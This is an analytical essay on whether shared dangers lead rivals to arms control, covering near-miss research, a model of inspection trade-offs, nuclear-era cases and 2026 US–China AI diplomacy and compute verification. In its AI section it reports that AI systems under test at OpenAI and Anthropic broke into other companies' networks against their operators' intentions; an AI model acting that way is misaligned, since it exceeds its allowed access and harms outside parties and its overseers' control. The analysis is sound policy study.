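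In one of their experiments, which they described with Peter Madsen in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2011, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover. All of them were told that a severe sandstorm was 95 percent likely and that such a storm had a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels. Half were also told that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About 75 percent of that group chose to drive on, compared with 13 percent of the others.

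A study of floods and hurricanes gave similar results. According to Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*, researchers asked people about buying flood insurance or evacuating before a hurricane. Those who had experienced a near-miss bought less insurance, sometimes none, and were less willing to evacuate than those who had not. The participants included experts in risk analysis and natural disasters, who made the same mistake as the general public.

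How a near-miss affects people's behavior depends heavily on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risk when they saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur. The effect weakens when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first kind "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". If a house survives a mudslide because of where some trees happened to stand, the near-miss is resilient to an owner who notices that the house survived and vulnerable to one who notices that the trees saved it.

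In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told some people about an earlier hurricane that had done no harm, told others about one with obvious bad consequences, and gave a third group no information. The first group was the least likely to protect themselves. They had become more optimistic, though their general appetite for risk had not changed.

The same experiment suggests that a vivid near-miss may only cancel the false reassurance, leaving people about as careful as if they had heard of no near-miss. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* summarizes the research as showing that people are "much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming." This counts against Cohen's expectation that a frightened leader will become more careful than before.

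The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile if we consider what people felt. Most of Dillon and Tinsley's participants read about a danger and made a choice, whereas Khrushchev spent days expecting a war that he might have caused. A rival also reacts to people's decisions, unlike a storm. Cohen asserts that fear affects world leaders more strongly than it affects students in a laboratory, but he can't test this directly. And some people treat natural near-misses sensibly. Dillon acknowledges an earlier study of South Carolina residents, which found that a needless evacuation before Hurricane Bertha in 1996 had little effect on their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

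The experiments explain at least one part of nuclear history that Cohen's theory doesn't. They explain why American officials came out of the Cuban missile crisis more confident in their ability to manage force. The officials had been afraid, but they saw the outcome as a success and credited their own skill, partly because they did not know about the worst of the dangers and knew little about how luck had helped them.

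### When inspection reveals too much

Even leaders who have drawn the right lesson may be unable to agree on limits. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspectors who see enough to verify compliance may also see enough to help their own side attack or race more effectively. This problem can block a deal even though an arms race costs both sides money and both would do better to negotiate the result they expect from the race without running it. Fear of cheating does not fully explain the failure to agree, because inspectors can detect cheating.

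Their model has one state that might arm, the host, and one that watches it, the inspector. In slightly simplified form, let *q* be the chance that the inspector catches a year of secret arming, *p* the chance that a year of arming succeeds, *c* its cost, and *d* the value of next year's payoff as a fraction of this year's. *G* is how much better off the host would be after arming successfully than after getting caught. *S* is the total that the two states save by having a deal. The host will comply if:

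*d* × [*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *d* × *p* × *G* − *c*

The left side is the most the host can expect to lose by cheating. The deal can offer a reward of at most *S*, which the host forfeits if arming succeeds and becomes obvious or if the inspector finds out first. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. Coe and Vaynman call this condition the transparency requirement, and it sets a minimum for *q*.

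Their security requirement sets a maximum. Let *E* be what the inspector could get by attacking or racing with the information it has gained, which rises as *q* rises. *N* is the host's payoff once armed, and *R* its payoff if there is no deal. The requirement is:

1 + *dE* − *c* + *d* × [*pN* + (1 − *p*)*R*] ≤ 1/(1 − *d*)

The right side is the total value of lasting peace, counting each year as worth 1. The left side adds up what the two states could get by breaking the deal. The inspector could exploit what it has seen, and the host could expel the inspectors and arm openly. If that sum is larger than the value of peace, no division of the benefits will keep both states in the deal.

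An example with invented numbers shows how narrow the gap can be. If *d* is 0.9, lasting peace is worth 10. Without a deal the inspector gets 6 and the host 3, so a deal adds 1 to their total. Arming lowers the host's payoff by 0.1 a year, has a 20 percent chance of success each year, and would raise that payoff to 7.5 if it succeeded. To meet the first requirement, inspections must catch roughly three-quarters of cheating. To meet the second, they can raise the inspector's payoff from a fight, which starts at 6, to at most about 6.2. If inspections that thorough also revealed enough about the host's forces to raise it to 6.5, there would be no deal, although both states would have gained from one.

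Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, cheating by the inspected state would only start the arms race that would have happened without a deal. They reach similar results when they extend the model so that both sides can arm.

The severity of the trade-off depends on the weapon and the country. Plants that make nuclear explosive material are few, large and slow, so inspectors can watch them without visiting many other sites. Assembling the material into bombs is quick, needs little space and could happen at many military bases, so a ban on assembly would require far more intrusive inspections. A limit of a hundred weapons needs less checking than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter less. A country with a free press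 and civilian-run plants has less to hide from inspectors than a secretive state whose army runs the plants.

Khrushchev says in his memoirs that he refused inspectors because they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, which closely fits the model. Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern elsewhere. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, even though it had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, because it thought the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

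The model explains timing less well. In August 1962 the Soviet Union rejected a limited test ban that needed no inspectors, and in 1967 it refused to discuss limits on missile defenses, although satellites could already see the large sites. The trade-off was mild in both cases, yet there was no deal. Coe and Vaynman also argue that domestic opposition matters mainly because inspections are too weak to satisfy hawks. This underrates opponents such as the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to continue testing whether or not Soviet cheating could be detected, because they thought testing would keep the United States ahead.

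### Seven candidate conditions

These theories and the earlier history suggest seven conditions that might turn a shared danger into a limit:

1. Both leaderships feel the danger, and blame the situation as well as the rival.
2. Somebody has already drafted a proposal.
3. Each side can check compliance without much intrusion.
4. The limit costs little military advantage.
5. Leaders can carry their armed forces and legislatures with them.
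6. The rivals are at parity, or expect to be.
7. Few parties have to agree.

Blame matters in the first condition because a leader who thinks the rival alone caused the danger will want to weaken the rival, while one who thinks events nearly escaped everyone's control will want rules. Khrushchev and Kennedy both put some of the blame on the situation, Khrushchev when he complained about the stray U-2 over Siberia and Kennedy when he remarked that events had become nearly unmanageable.

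The next table applies the conditions to nine cases. Only two, the limited test ban and the INF Treaty, led to a limit on weapons or testing. The superpowers also agreed on the hotline, but it limited neither. For the India–Pakistan cases and the false alarms, the grades refer to the limits the two rivals were discussing at the time.

| Case | 1. Danger felt | 2. Draft ready | 3. Easy to check | 4. Low military cost | 5. Support at home | 6. Parity | 7. Few parties | Agreed? |
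|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International atomic control, 1946 | Partly | No | No | No | Doubtful | No | Partly | No |
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limited test ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Doubtful | No | Yes | No |
| American false alarms, 1979–80 | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
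| INF Treaty, 1987 | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India and Pakistan, 1999 | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| India and Pakistan, 2001–02 | Partly | Partly | No | No | Doubtful | Partly | No | No |
| India and Pakistan, 2025 | No | Partly | No | No | Doubtful | Partly | No | No |

Many of these grades are debatable, and the failures need some explanation.

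### After Hiroshima

The first attempt came in June 1946, while the danger was still fresh. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of the atomic industry worldwide. The authority would punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. Andrei Gromyko, then the Soviet delegate, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out controls.

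Each plan would have left the other side exposed while it was being carried out. Baruch's would have let the United States keep its monopoly while foreigners inspected Soviet industry. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs without knowing what the Soviet Union was building. This was an extreme form of the transparency–security trade-off, made worse by the disparity in power.

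The destruction of Hiroshima was also a poor example of a shared danger, because although it frightened people everywhere, Soviet leaders had particular reason to fear the United States. The historian David Holloway describes the Soviet bomb project as small before August 1945. It became urgent almost immediately afterwards, and by the time Baruch spoke, Stalin had no intention of stopping it.

### False alarms that changed procedures

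By 1979 the superpowers had parity, satellites and a finished treaty. In June of that year, President Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, which set ceilings on long-range weapons. The false alarm from the training exercise came that November, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused two more within four days.

Moscow learned about the November alarm, and Brezhnev wrote privately to Carter about how dangerous such errors were. Marshall Shulman, a Soviet specialist at the State Department, noted that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him, according to documents later published by the National Security Archive. The main response was technical. The military built a separate software-testing facility so that no exercise could reach the live system again.

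During the false alarms, officers checked other sensors, found no missiles and stood the forces down, so the system seemed to have worked. Dillon and Tinsley would expect an organization to treat such a near-miss as a success. But we can't tell from the alarms whether a properly frightened government would have ratified SALT II, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 and Carter then asked the Senate to put the treaty aside.

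### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following February their prime ministers met in Lahore and promised measures to reduce nuclear risk. Within months, Pakistani soldiers had crossed into the Kargil district of Indian-controlled Kashmir. History News Network puts the dead at 474 Indian soldiers and nearly 1,000 Pakistanis, and quotes a British minister who thought the two countries had come "very close to a nuclear exchange." How close they came is disputed. The war did not make Pakistan's army more cautious for long, and Musharraf, the general behind it, seized power that October.

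The second crisis began when gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001. The two armies stayed mobilized against each other for ten months. Cohen dates Musharraf's fear of nuclear war to May 2002. He reports that deaths in Kashmir rose from 30 in 1988 to more than 4,500 in 2001, then fell by 2012 almost to the level of the years before 1990. Fear of nuclear war may explain part of the decline, but so may American pressure on Pakistan after September 11 and two attempts by militants to kill Musharraf in December 2003.

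Like the hotline, the agreements that followed did not limit any weapon. In 2005 India and Pakistan agreed to warn each other before testing ballistic missiles, and in 2007 they agreed to report nuclear accidents to each other. Pakistan had proposed mutual restraint on missiles and nuclear forces in 1998, but India rejected it, partly because India also arms against China. A ceiling that looked fair between India and Pakistan would have left India further behind China. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), David Trachtenberg similarly argues that the United States has to deter Russia and China together, and that what is enough to deter one may not be enough for both.

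The calm in Kashmir did not last either. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near the town of Pahalgam. On May 7 India struck targets in Pakistan, and the two countries exchanged missile, drone and air attacks until a ceasefire on May 10. Both governments told their publics that they had won, and a government that sees a near-miss as a victory has little reason to change anything. India also suspended its part in an old restraint, the 1960 treaty on sharing the Indus rivers, and the crisis produced no new one. Musharraf had been out of power since 2008, and his successors had not inherited whatever he learned in 2002.

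### Two treaties, one fright

The most informative comparison is between two nuclear test ban treaties that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union considered in the summer of 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They signed the limited ban but failed to agree on the comprehensive one. Both drafts dated from August 1962, and the leaders, the recent crisis and the American lead in missiles were the same for both.

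Fear was the same in both cases, so it can't explain that difference, and neither can the readiness of the drafts, the number of parties or the balance of forces. The remaining explanations are verification, what the military had to give up, and support at home. The limited ban had three advantages that the comprehensive ban lacked. It needed no inspectors, it let the weapons laboratories keep testing underground, and it won the Joint Chiefs' support in return for concessions.

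These differences all favored the limited ban, so the comparison can't show which mattered most. The order of events helps a little. Khrushchev ruled out inspectors on the first day of the Moscow talks, before the comprehensive treaty could reach the Joint Chiefs or the Senate. The dispute over inspections therefore stopped that treaty first, but the other obstacles might have stopped it later.

Fear may have reduced how much checking the Americans thought they needed. According to Burr and Montford, McNamara told colleagues that the country would be in more danger without a test ban than with an imperfectly checked one, which was a reason to tolerate weaker inspection. But Christian Herter, Eisenhower's secretary of state, had been willing to accept an imperfect system well before the Cuban crisis, and conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad one. The fall in the American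 demand from about 20 inspection visits a year to seven also owed a lot to better data on Soviet earthquakes. At most, fear brought the two sides closer, and they were still four visits apart when the talks began.

The limited ban also failed once, in August 1962, before the Cuban crisis and the worst of the Soviet quarrel with China. Fear may therefore have been one cause of the later agreement, but the comparison between treaties shows that fear could achieve little when the terms were difficult.

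### Which conditions matter most

A limit on weapons or tests seems to need a way of checking compliance that both sides can tolerate. The INF Treaty shows that such checks need not be light. Its inspections were the most intrusive of the Cold War, but Gorbachev had decided that letting foreigners in was an acceptable risk, and the treaty confined most inspectors to places connected with one class of missile. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the trade-off had become mild. The third condition is therefore too narrow as stated. It should be that the host wants the deal more than it fears the inspectors.

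Support at home also looks necessary, though this is almost true by definition, since a treaty that the Senate or the generals can block won't take effect. Leaders can win that support through concessions. Kennedy did so by agreeing to a large program of underground testing, which reduced the value of the test ban.

Rivals rarely seem to accept limits that require much military sacrifice. The hotline required none, and the limited test ban let most weapons design continue. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more missiles than the United States did, but the treaty also eliminated the American Pershing II. Rivals can accept the same limit for different reasons. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that in the talks that led to START I, each superpower used its own idea of "strategic stability" to promote cuts that suited it.

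Whether rivals need parity before accepting limits depends on the kind of limit. The Soviet Union was far behind when it agreed to the hotline and the limited test ban, so parity isn't needed for modest measures. It seems to matter for ceilings on the number of weapons. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the 1972 freeze on missile launchers, but the Soviet refusal of 1967 suggests that the Soviet Union's catching up also mattered.

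Shared danger seems to help rivals accept limits, but it doesn't seem to be necessary. SALT I followed no recent scare, and a War on the Rocks analysis of a broader range of agreements finds that arms control is possible in both tense and calmer periods. Fear gives leaders a reason to spend time and political capital on a problem they have been neglecting. This is probably why the two sides agreed on the hotline within eight months of the crisis, after four years without progress.

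A finished draft agreement helps because fear fades, and negotiators need something to sign before it does. Having few parties also helps, although two powers can agree on a text first and then press everyone else to sign, as they did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

The list may also be missing political upheaval inside a rival state. In a 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that a new leader or social unrest can make arms control easier by making the rival's future behavior uncertain, according to a summary by New Books Network. Gorbachev's rise would fit this argument, but the Cuban crisis would not, since both leaders had been in office for some time.

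### What nine cases cannot show

Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of seven conditions, which can combine in 128 ways even if each is simply present or absent. In the table, a ready draft and a small number of parties are both fully present in the same five cases, so we can't tell their effects apart. Support at home matches the outcome exactly, which is suspicious because it is much easier to say that a leader could win Senate approval when we know that he did.

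Chance alone could also produce an impressive pattern. If a condition has no effect but is present in five of the nine cases, the probability that it appears in all three successes is 10 in 84, or about 12 percent. With seven such independent conditions, the probability that at least one appears in every success is about 59 percent.

The cases are also not independent. Three of them involve Kennedy and Khrushchev in a single year, and the later India–Pakistan crises grew out of the earlier ones. All nine concern nuclear weapons, which everyone knew could destroy a city. The table can include only the dangers that became known. Any false alarms that stayed secret belong among the failures, and nobody can count them.

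## Has AI produced a comparable shared scare, and what have the United States and China done?

No known AI incident has frightened the American and Chinese governments as the Cuban missile crisis frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev. Two kinds of incident in 2026 have prompted the comparison. In the spring, the American military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false report an analyst had written with a chatbot's help. By September, two AI companies had also disclosed that systems they were testing had broken into other companies' networks. That month the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. These measures don't limit the technology, and the evidence that the incidents led to them is mostly their timing.

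### A false report about a Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the ship incident for CNN on September 18, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the American war with Iran that spring, a report circulated in the military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military began planning to intercept the ship.

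An analyst at Special Operations Command wrote the report, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), a summary of CNN's story. The analyst gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot combined this with public information and classified signals intelligence, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which apparently made it look like any other.

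Armed troops were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and found the mistake. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war."

CNN's story relies on four anonymous sources. Only two described the boarding party, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Other outlets repeated the story without confirming it.

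The chatbot made the first error, but the analyst circulated its answer as intelligence, and commanders prepared to act before anyone had traced its source. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), CNN thought the episode showed the danger of people making momentous decisions on false information, rather than of AI "going out of control."

Pressure to adopt AI quickly probably made such a mistake more likely. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to create an "AI-first" military and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers." Yet Schuler, citing CNN's reporting, notes that the armed forces and intelligence agencies have no single standard for checking AI-generated information.

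### How close was it to another Cuba?

Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction and that almost nobody seems to care. But for extinction to follow, the Americans would have had to board the ship, China would have had to respond with force, and the fighting would have had to escalate to a large nuclear war. The United States and the Soviet Union were much closer to such a war in October 1962, when nuclear weapons were already in Cuba and an invasion force had assembled in Florida.

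A similar mistake in 1993 did not lead to war. American intelligence wrongly reported that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port, with China's agreement, and found no such ingredients. China was angry, but the dispute remained diplomatic. The case is only partly reassuring, because an armed boarding during a war could have gone much worse. But it does suggest that "almost started a war" is one source's guess about what China would have done.

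The comparison with the Cuban missile crisis is weakest on whether leaders were afraid. There is no sign that Chinese leaders or President Trump knew about the planned boarding at the time. Cohen's theory is that fear makes leaders cautious when they live through a crisis, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did, and reading about a canceled operation months later is unlikely to have the same effect.

Beijing had good reason to see itself as endangered once the story came out, because the ship was Chinese. The clearest Chinese reaction came two days later in a article in the state-run Global Times, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026). Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the newspaper that cooperation on AI safety was a practical requirement for managing crises, and that it need not involve sharing algorithms, military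 models or sensitive data. Feng quoted no government official, and discussed the risks of American military AI without mentioning China's own.

American officers may even find the episode reassuring. Dillon and Tinsley would expect them to count it as a success because somebody checked the report in time. The response might then be only a change in procedures, as it was after the false alarm of November 1979.

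### AI tests that reached other companies' networks

The other incidents happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies. Biddle writes that both reported cases of software breaking into other firms' networks during what were meant to be routine internal tests. He compares the tests to a disastrous demonstration in which people launch a guided missile and it veers off course.

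The machines' own behavior played a larger part here than in the ship incident. Engineers had given the software a task and were responsible for containing it, but they had not expected it to attack outsiders. This comes closer to loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and cannot reliably be stopped. The incidents meet the first condition, but meeting the second would require evidence that the companies had tried to stop their systems and failed.

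In July, members of the House of Representatives proposed a law requiring an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems. Public attention rose sharply on September 8, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that AI's builders believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance above 10 percent. By the end of the month, Biddle was describing a "global panic," and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed halting AI development.

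Biddle thinks much of this panic was misplaced. In his view, people had read bad intentions into software that had merely behaved unexpectedly, and nobody had clearly explained how a chatbot could end humanity. Some spoke of new biological weapons and others of thousands of AI agents attacking vital infrastructure at once, but the details remained vague. This is a fair criticism of the extinction forecasts, which, like nuclear winter, concern something nobody has experienced. It applies less to concern about the break-ins, because they had already happened and software can do damage without bad intentions.

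Unlike the planned boarding, these incidents became public because the companies disclosed them, so both governments could learn about them while alarm was highest, but it is less clear that either felt threatened. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), Trump and some of his allies opposed drastic curbs on AI despite the warnings. Beijing could reasonably regard the break-ins as a problem with American companies.

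China had older worries of its own. In a 2021 position paper, its government warned that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts, according to Lonergan (2026) in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*. Lonergan adds that Beijing also sees AI as a possible danger to the Communist Party's rule, a fear that Washington doesn't share.

### From nuclear weapons to an incident channel

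The two governments made their first joint statement on the subject in November 2024, well before the 2026 incidents, when President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The agreement covered only that decision, although it is the most important one, and included no way to check whether either side was complying.

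Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. On July 24, just after Trump said that he and Xi would discuss AI, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China was willing to carry out the two leaders' "important consensus" on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). Lin did not describe the consensus, which presumably dated from the May meeting.

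On the weekend of September 19–20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. According to Lonergan, the Americans proposed a dialogue in which each government would notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent said that moving "from opaque to more transparency" was very important for the world's two leading AI powers.

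At a White House meeting on September 24, Xi urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Earlier that month, Trump had said that "whoever wins AI wins." Two days after the meeting, both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI by November. China's foreign ministry announced that they had also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called the ministry's statement light on details.

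Some commentators likened the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone." But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. The 1963 hotline agreement at least set up a specific link between two capitals. Lonergan classes the new measures as confidence-building rather than arms control because they do not limit either country's AI development or provide for enforcement or verification.

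The channel also probably would not have helped with the Chinese ship. Until just before the operation, the officers involved thought they were acting on ordinary intelligence, so they would have had no AI incident to report. And a military planning a surprise boarding is unlikely to ask the other side about the cargo first. If the boarding had gone ahead, the channel could have helped Washington explain its mistake quickly. It seems better suited to a case like the laboratory break-ins, in which a company knows that its software has reached a foreign network and can warn the country affected.

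### What each side said about Shenzhen

On Monday, November 16, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centers, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Three days later, Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they held hands and hugged briefly but left the dispute over chips unresolved.

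The US and Chinese leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That phrase is vague, and Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Bessent was more specific on CNBC on November 20. He said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence," the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military AI.

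The table compares the two governments' wording. Lonergan quotes the September statements, except China's statement on incidents, which ABC News paraphrases. The November entries come from Bessent's interview and Xinhua.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | A new one "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" |
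| Incidents, September | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication mechanism for AI-related incidents |
| Human control, November | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" |

The accounts match closely on incidents, which suggests that officials had negotiated that point. They differ on the dialogue, which Washington announced as new and Beijing described as a continuation. The American text partly supports Beijing's version, because it calls the November meeting the "next" exchange.

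The two accounts differ most on human control. Xinhua reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but it presents the sentence on AI only as something Xi said they should do. Xi's principle is very broad and would also cover civilian AI. Bessent's is narrower, but in the same interview he applied it both to "any" military decision, which would include routine targeting, and to "major" operations, which might exempt most of what armies use AI for. We can't tell from a spoken summary on television which of these the leaders meant, or whether Xi would accept either description.

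Even the stricter version would not have prevented the ship incident, because people were involved at every stage. An analyst consulted the chatbot, commanders planned the operation, and troops prepared to carry it out. They controlled the decision but based it on false information. A rule against such mistakes would have to require someone to check AI-generated intelligence before anyone acts on it, and neither government has announced one.

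The United States and China also do not entirely agree on what to call the technology. The White House said in September that both sides would use "super intelligence." China's foreign ministry responded that it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice of words, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA's report *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Xinhua was still writing "artificial intelligence" in November. The difference matters mainly because a channel for incidents needs a shared definition of what it covers.

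Bessent said competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. But he also said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. The chip controls serve the same purpose. They limit only China, so they are part of the race rather than a form of restraint. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced AI chip China can buy under license, and Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few while their country tried to develop its own chips.

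Little had changed by the end of November. On November 28, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Lonergan still described the November dialogue as upcoming on November 6, and Xinhua, in its account of Shenzhen, did not say whether the dialogue had taken place or whether the incident channel was open. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

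### Did the incidents lead to the agreements?

A few sources connect the incidents with the diplomacy, but none shows that one caused the other. The analysts in Feng's article used the ship to argue for cooperation, but their argument doesn't show why the governments acted. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), which reported the September agreement, linked the words "AI-related incidents" to the network's own coverage of OpenAI's disclosures, but that was an editor's choice. ABC News and Berkowitz reported the same agreement without mentioning either the ship or the laboratories. Bessent justified his proposal by comparing AI to "any cross-border activity," which does not sound like a reaction to a recent scare.

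The leaders had already reached some consensus on AI by July, so CNN's report did not start the talks between the two governments, although it appeared on a Friday and Bessent made his proposal that weekend. American officials could have known about the ship since the spring. If the White House heard of it before the May meeting in Beijing, it might have influenced the talks from the start, but this is speculation.

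The laboratory incidents are a more plausible influence. They were already alarming Congress in July, and they may help explain why the September agreement included a channel for incidents as well as a general dialogue. Governments that feared an accident would want to hear about it quickly, just as leaders who feared an accidental war wanted a hotline. But the channel has no defined duties, and two governments might also announce one like that if they wanted something friendly to show for a summit without committing to much. The agreement fits both explanations. Instructions to Bessent or He that mentioned the ship or the break-ins would help show which is right. The rules for the channel would help too, because a government that was really afraid of accidents would have reason to insist on prompt and detailed reports.

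## Do the conditions for nuclear restraint hold for AI?

Most of the seven conditions do not hold for a treaty that would halt or cap AI progress. They come closer to holding for a limit on something satellites can see, such as the size of data centers, although neither government is known to have proposed one. The table compares AI with the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

| Condition | Test ban, 1963 | AI, December 2026 |
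|---|---|---|
| Danger felt by both leaderships | Yes | Partly. Each mainly fears the other's lead |
| Draft ready | Yes, from governments | Partly. Private groups have written several |
| Easy to check | Yes | Yes for large sites, no for small ones or for research |
| Low military cost | Yes | No, unless the limit is narrow |
| Support at home | Yes | Doubtful |
| Parity | No | No, though the gap may be small |
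| Few parties | Yes | Partly. Two states lead, but companies do the work |

### Danger felt, and drafts without a government

American officials regard AI as dangerous. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the "ultimate threat" was somebody using biological data to make something ten times worse than Covid. But he also said, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over." The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) quotes both remarks in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*.

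Niall Ferguson thinks Beijing has good reason to be afraid too. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find serious flaws in widely used software, and he estimates that China would have nothing comparable for at least six months. Officials who mainly fear a rival's lead have a reason to race. Kennedy and Khrushchev also partly blamed a situation that had nearly slipped out of their control. The closest equivalent today is the use of AI in decisions about nuclear weapons, which Lonergan says worries both Washington and Beijing.

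Many draft AI treaties exist. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, has published a complete one. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the treaty would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model, and ban those above 10²⁴. The United States and China would initially form the executive council, which would act only by unanimous consent.

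Other drafts vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a threshold. The strictest of these would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and the most permissive above 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. All eight proposals come from researchers and campaigners, whereas the negotiators in Moscow in 1963 started from a text that two governments had formally offered and a third had studied for eleven months.

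### What outsiders could check

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips running for months in a data center. Researchers measure computing power in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts. Code and data can be copied onto a small drive, so most verification plans start with the chips.

New chips are the easiest to track. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, three firms make the memory they need, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Inspectors at a few factories could register each chip and track it to its data center.

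Chips already in use are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centers.

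Satellites can still find the big sites, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips needs large water-cooled machinery that looks out of place on a building of only 2,000 square meters. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container. In a single study using public images, an image-recognition program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the study assumes that nobody is hiding anything, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

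Electricity records are of limited help in identifying data centers, because a 10-megawatt load that runs day and night could also come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine.

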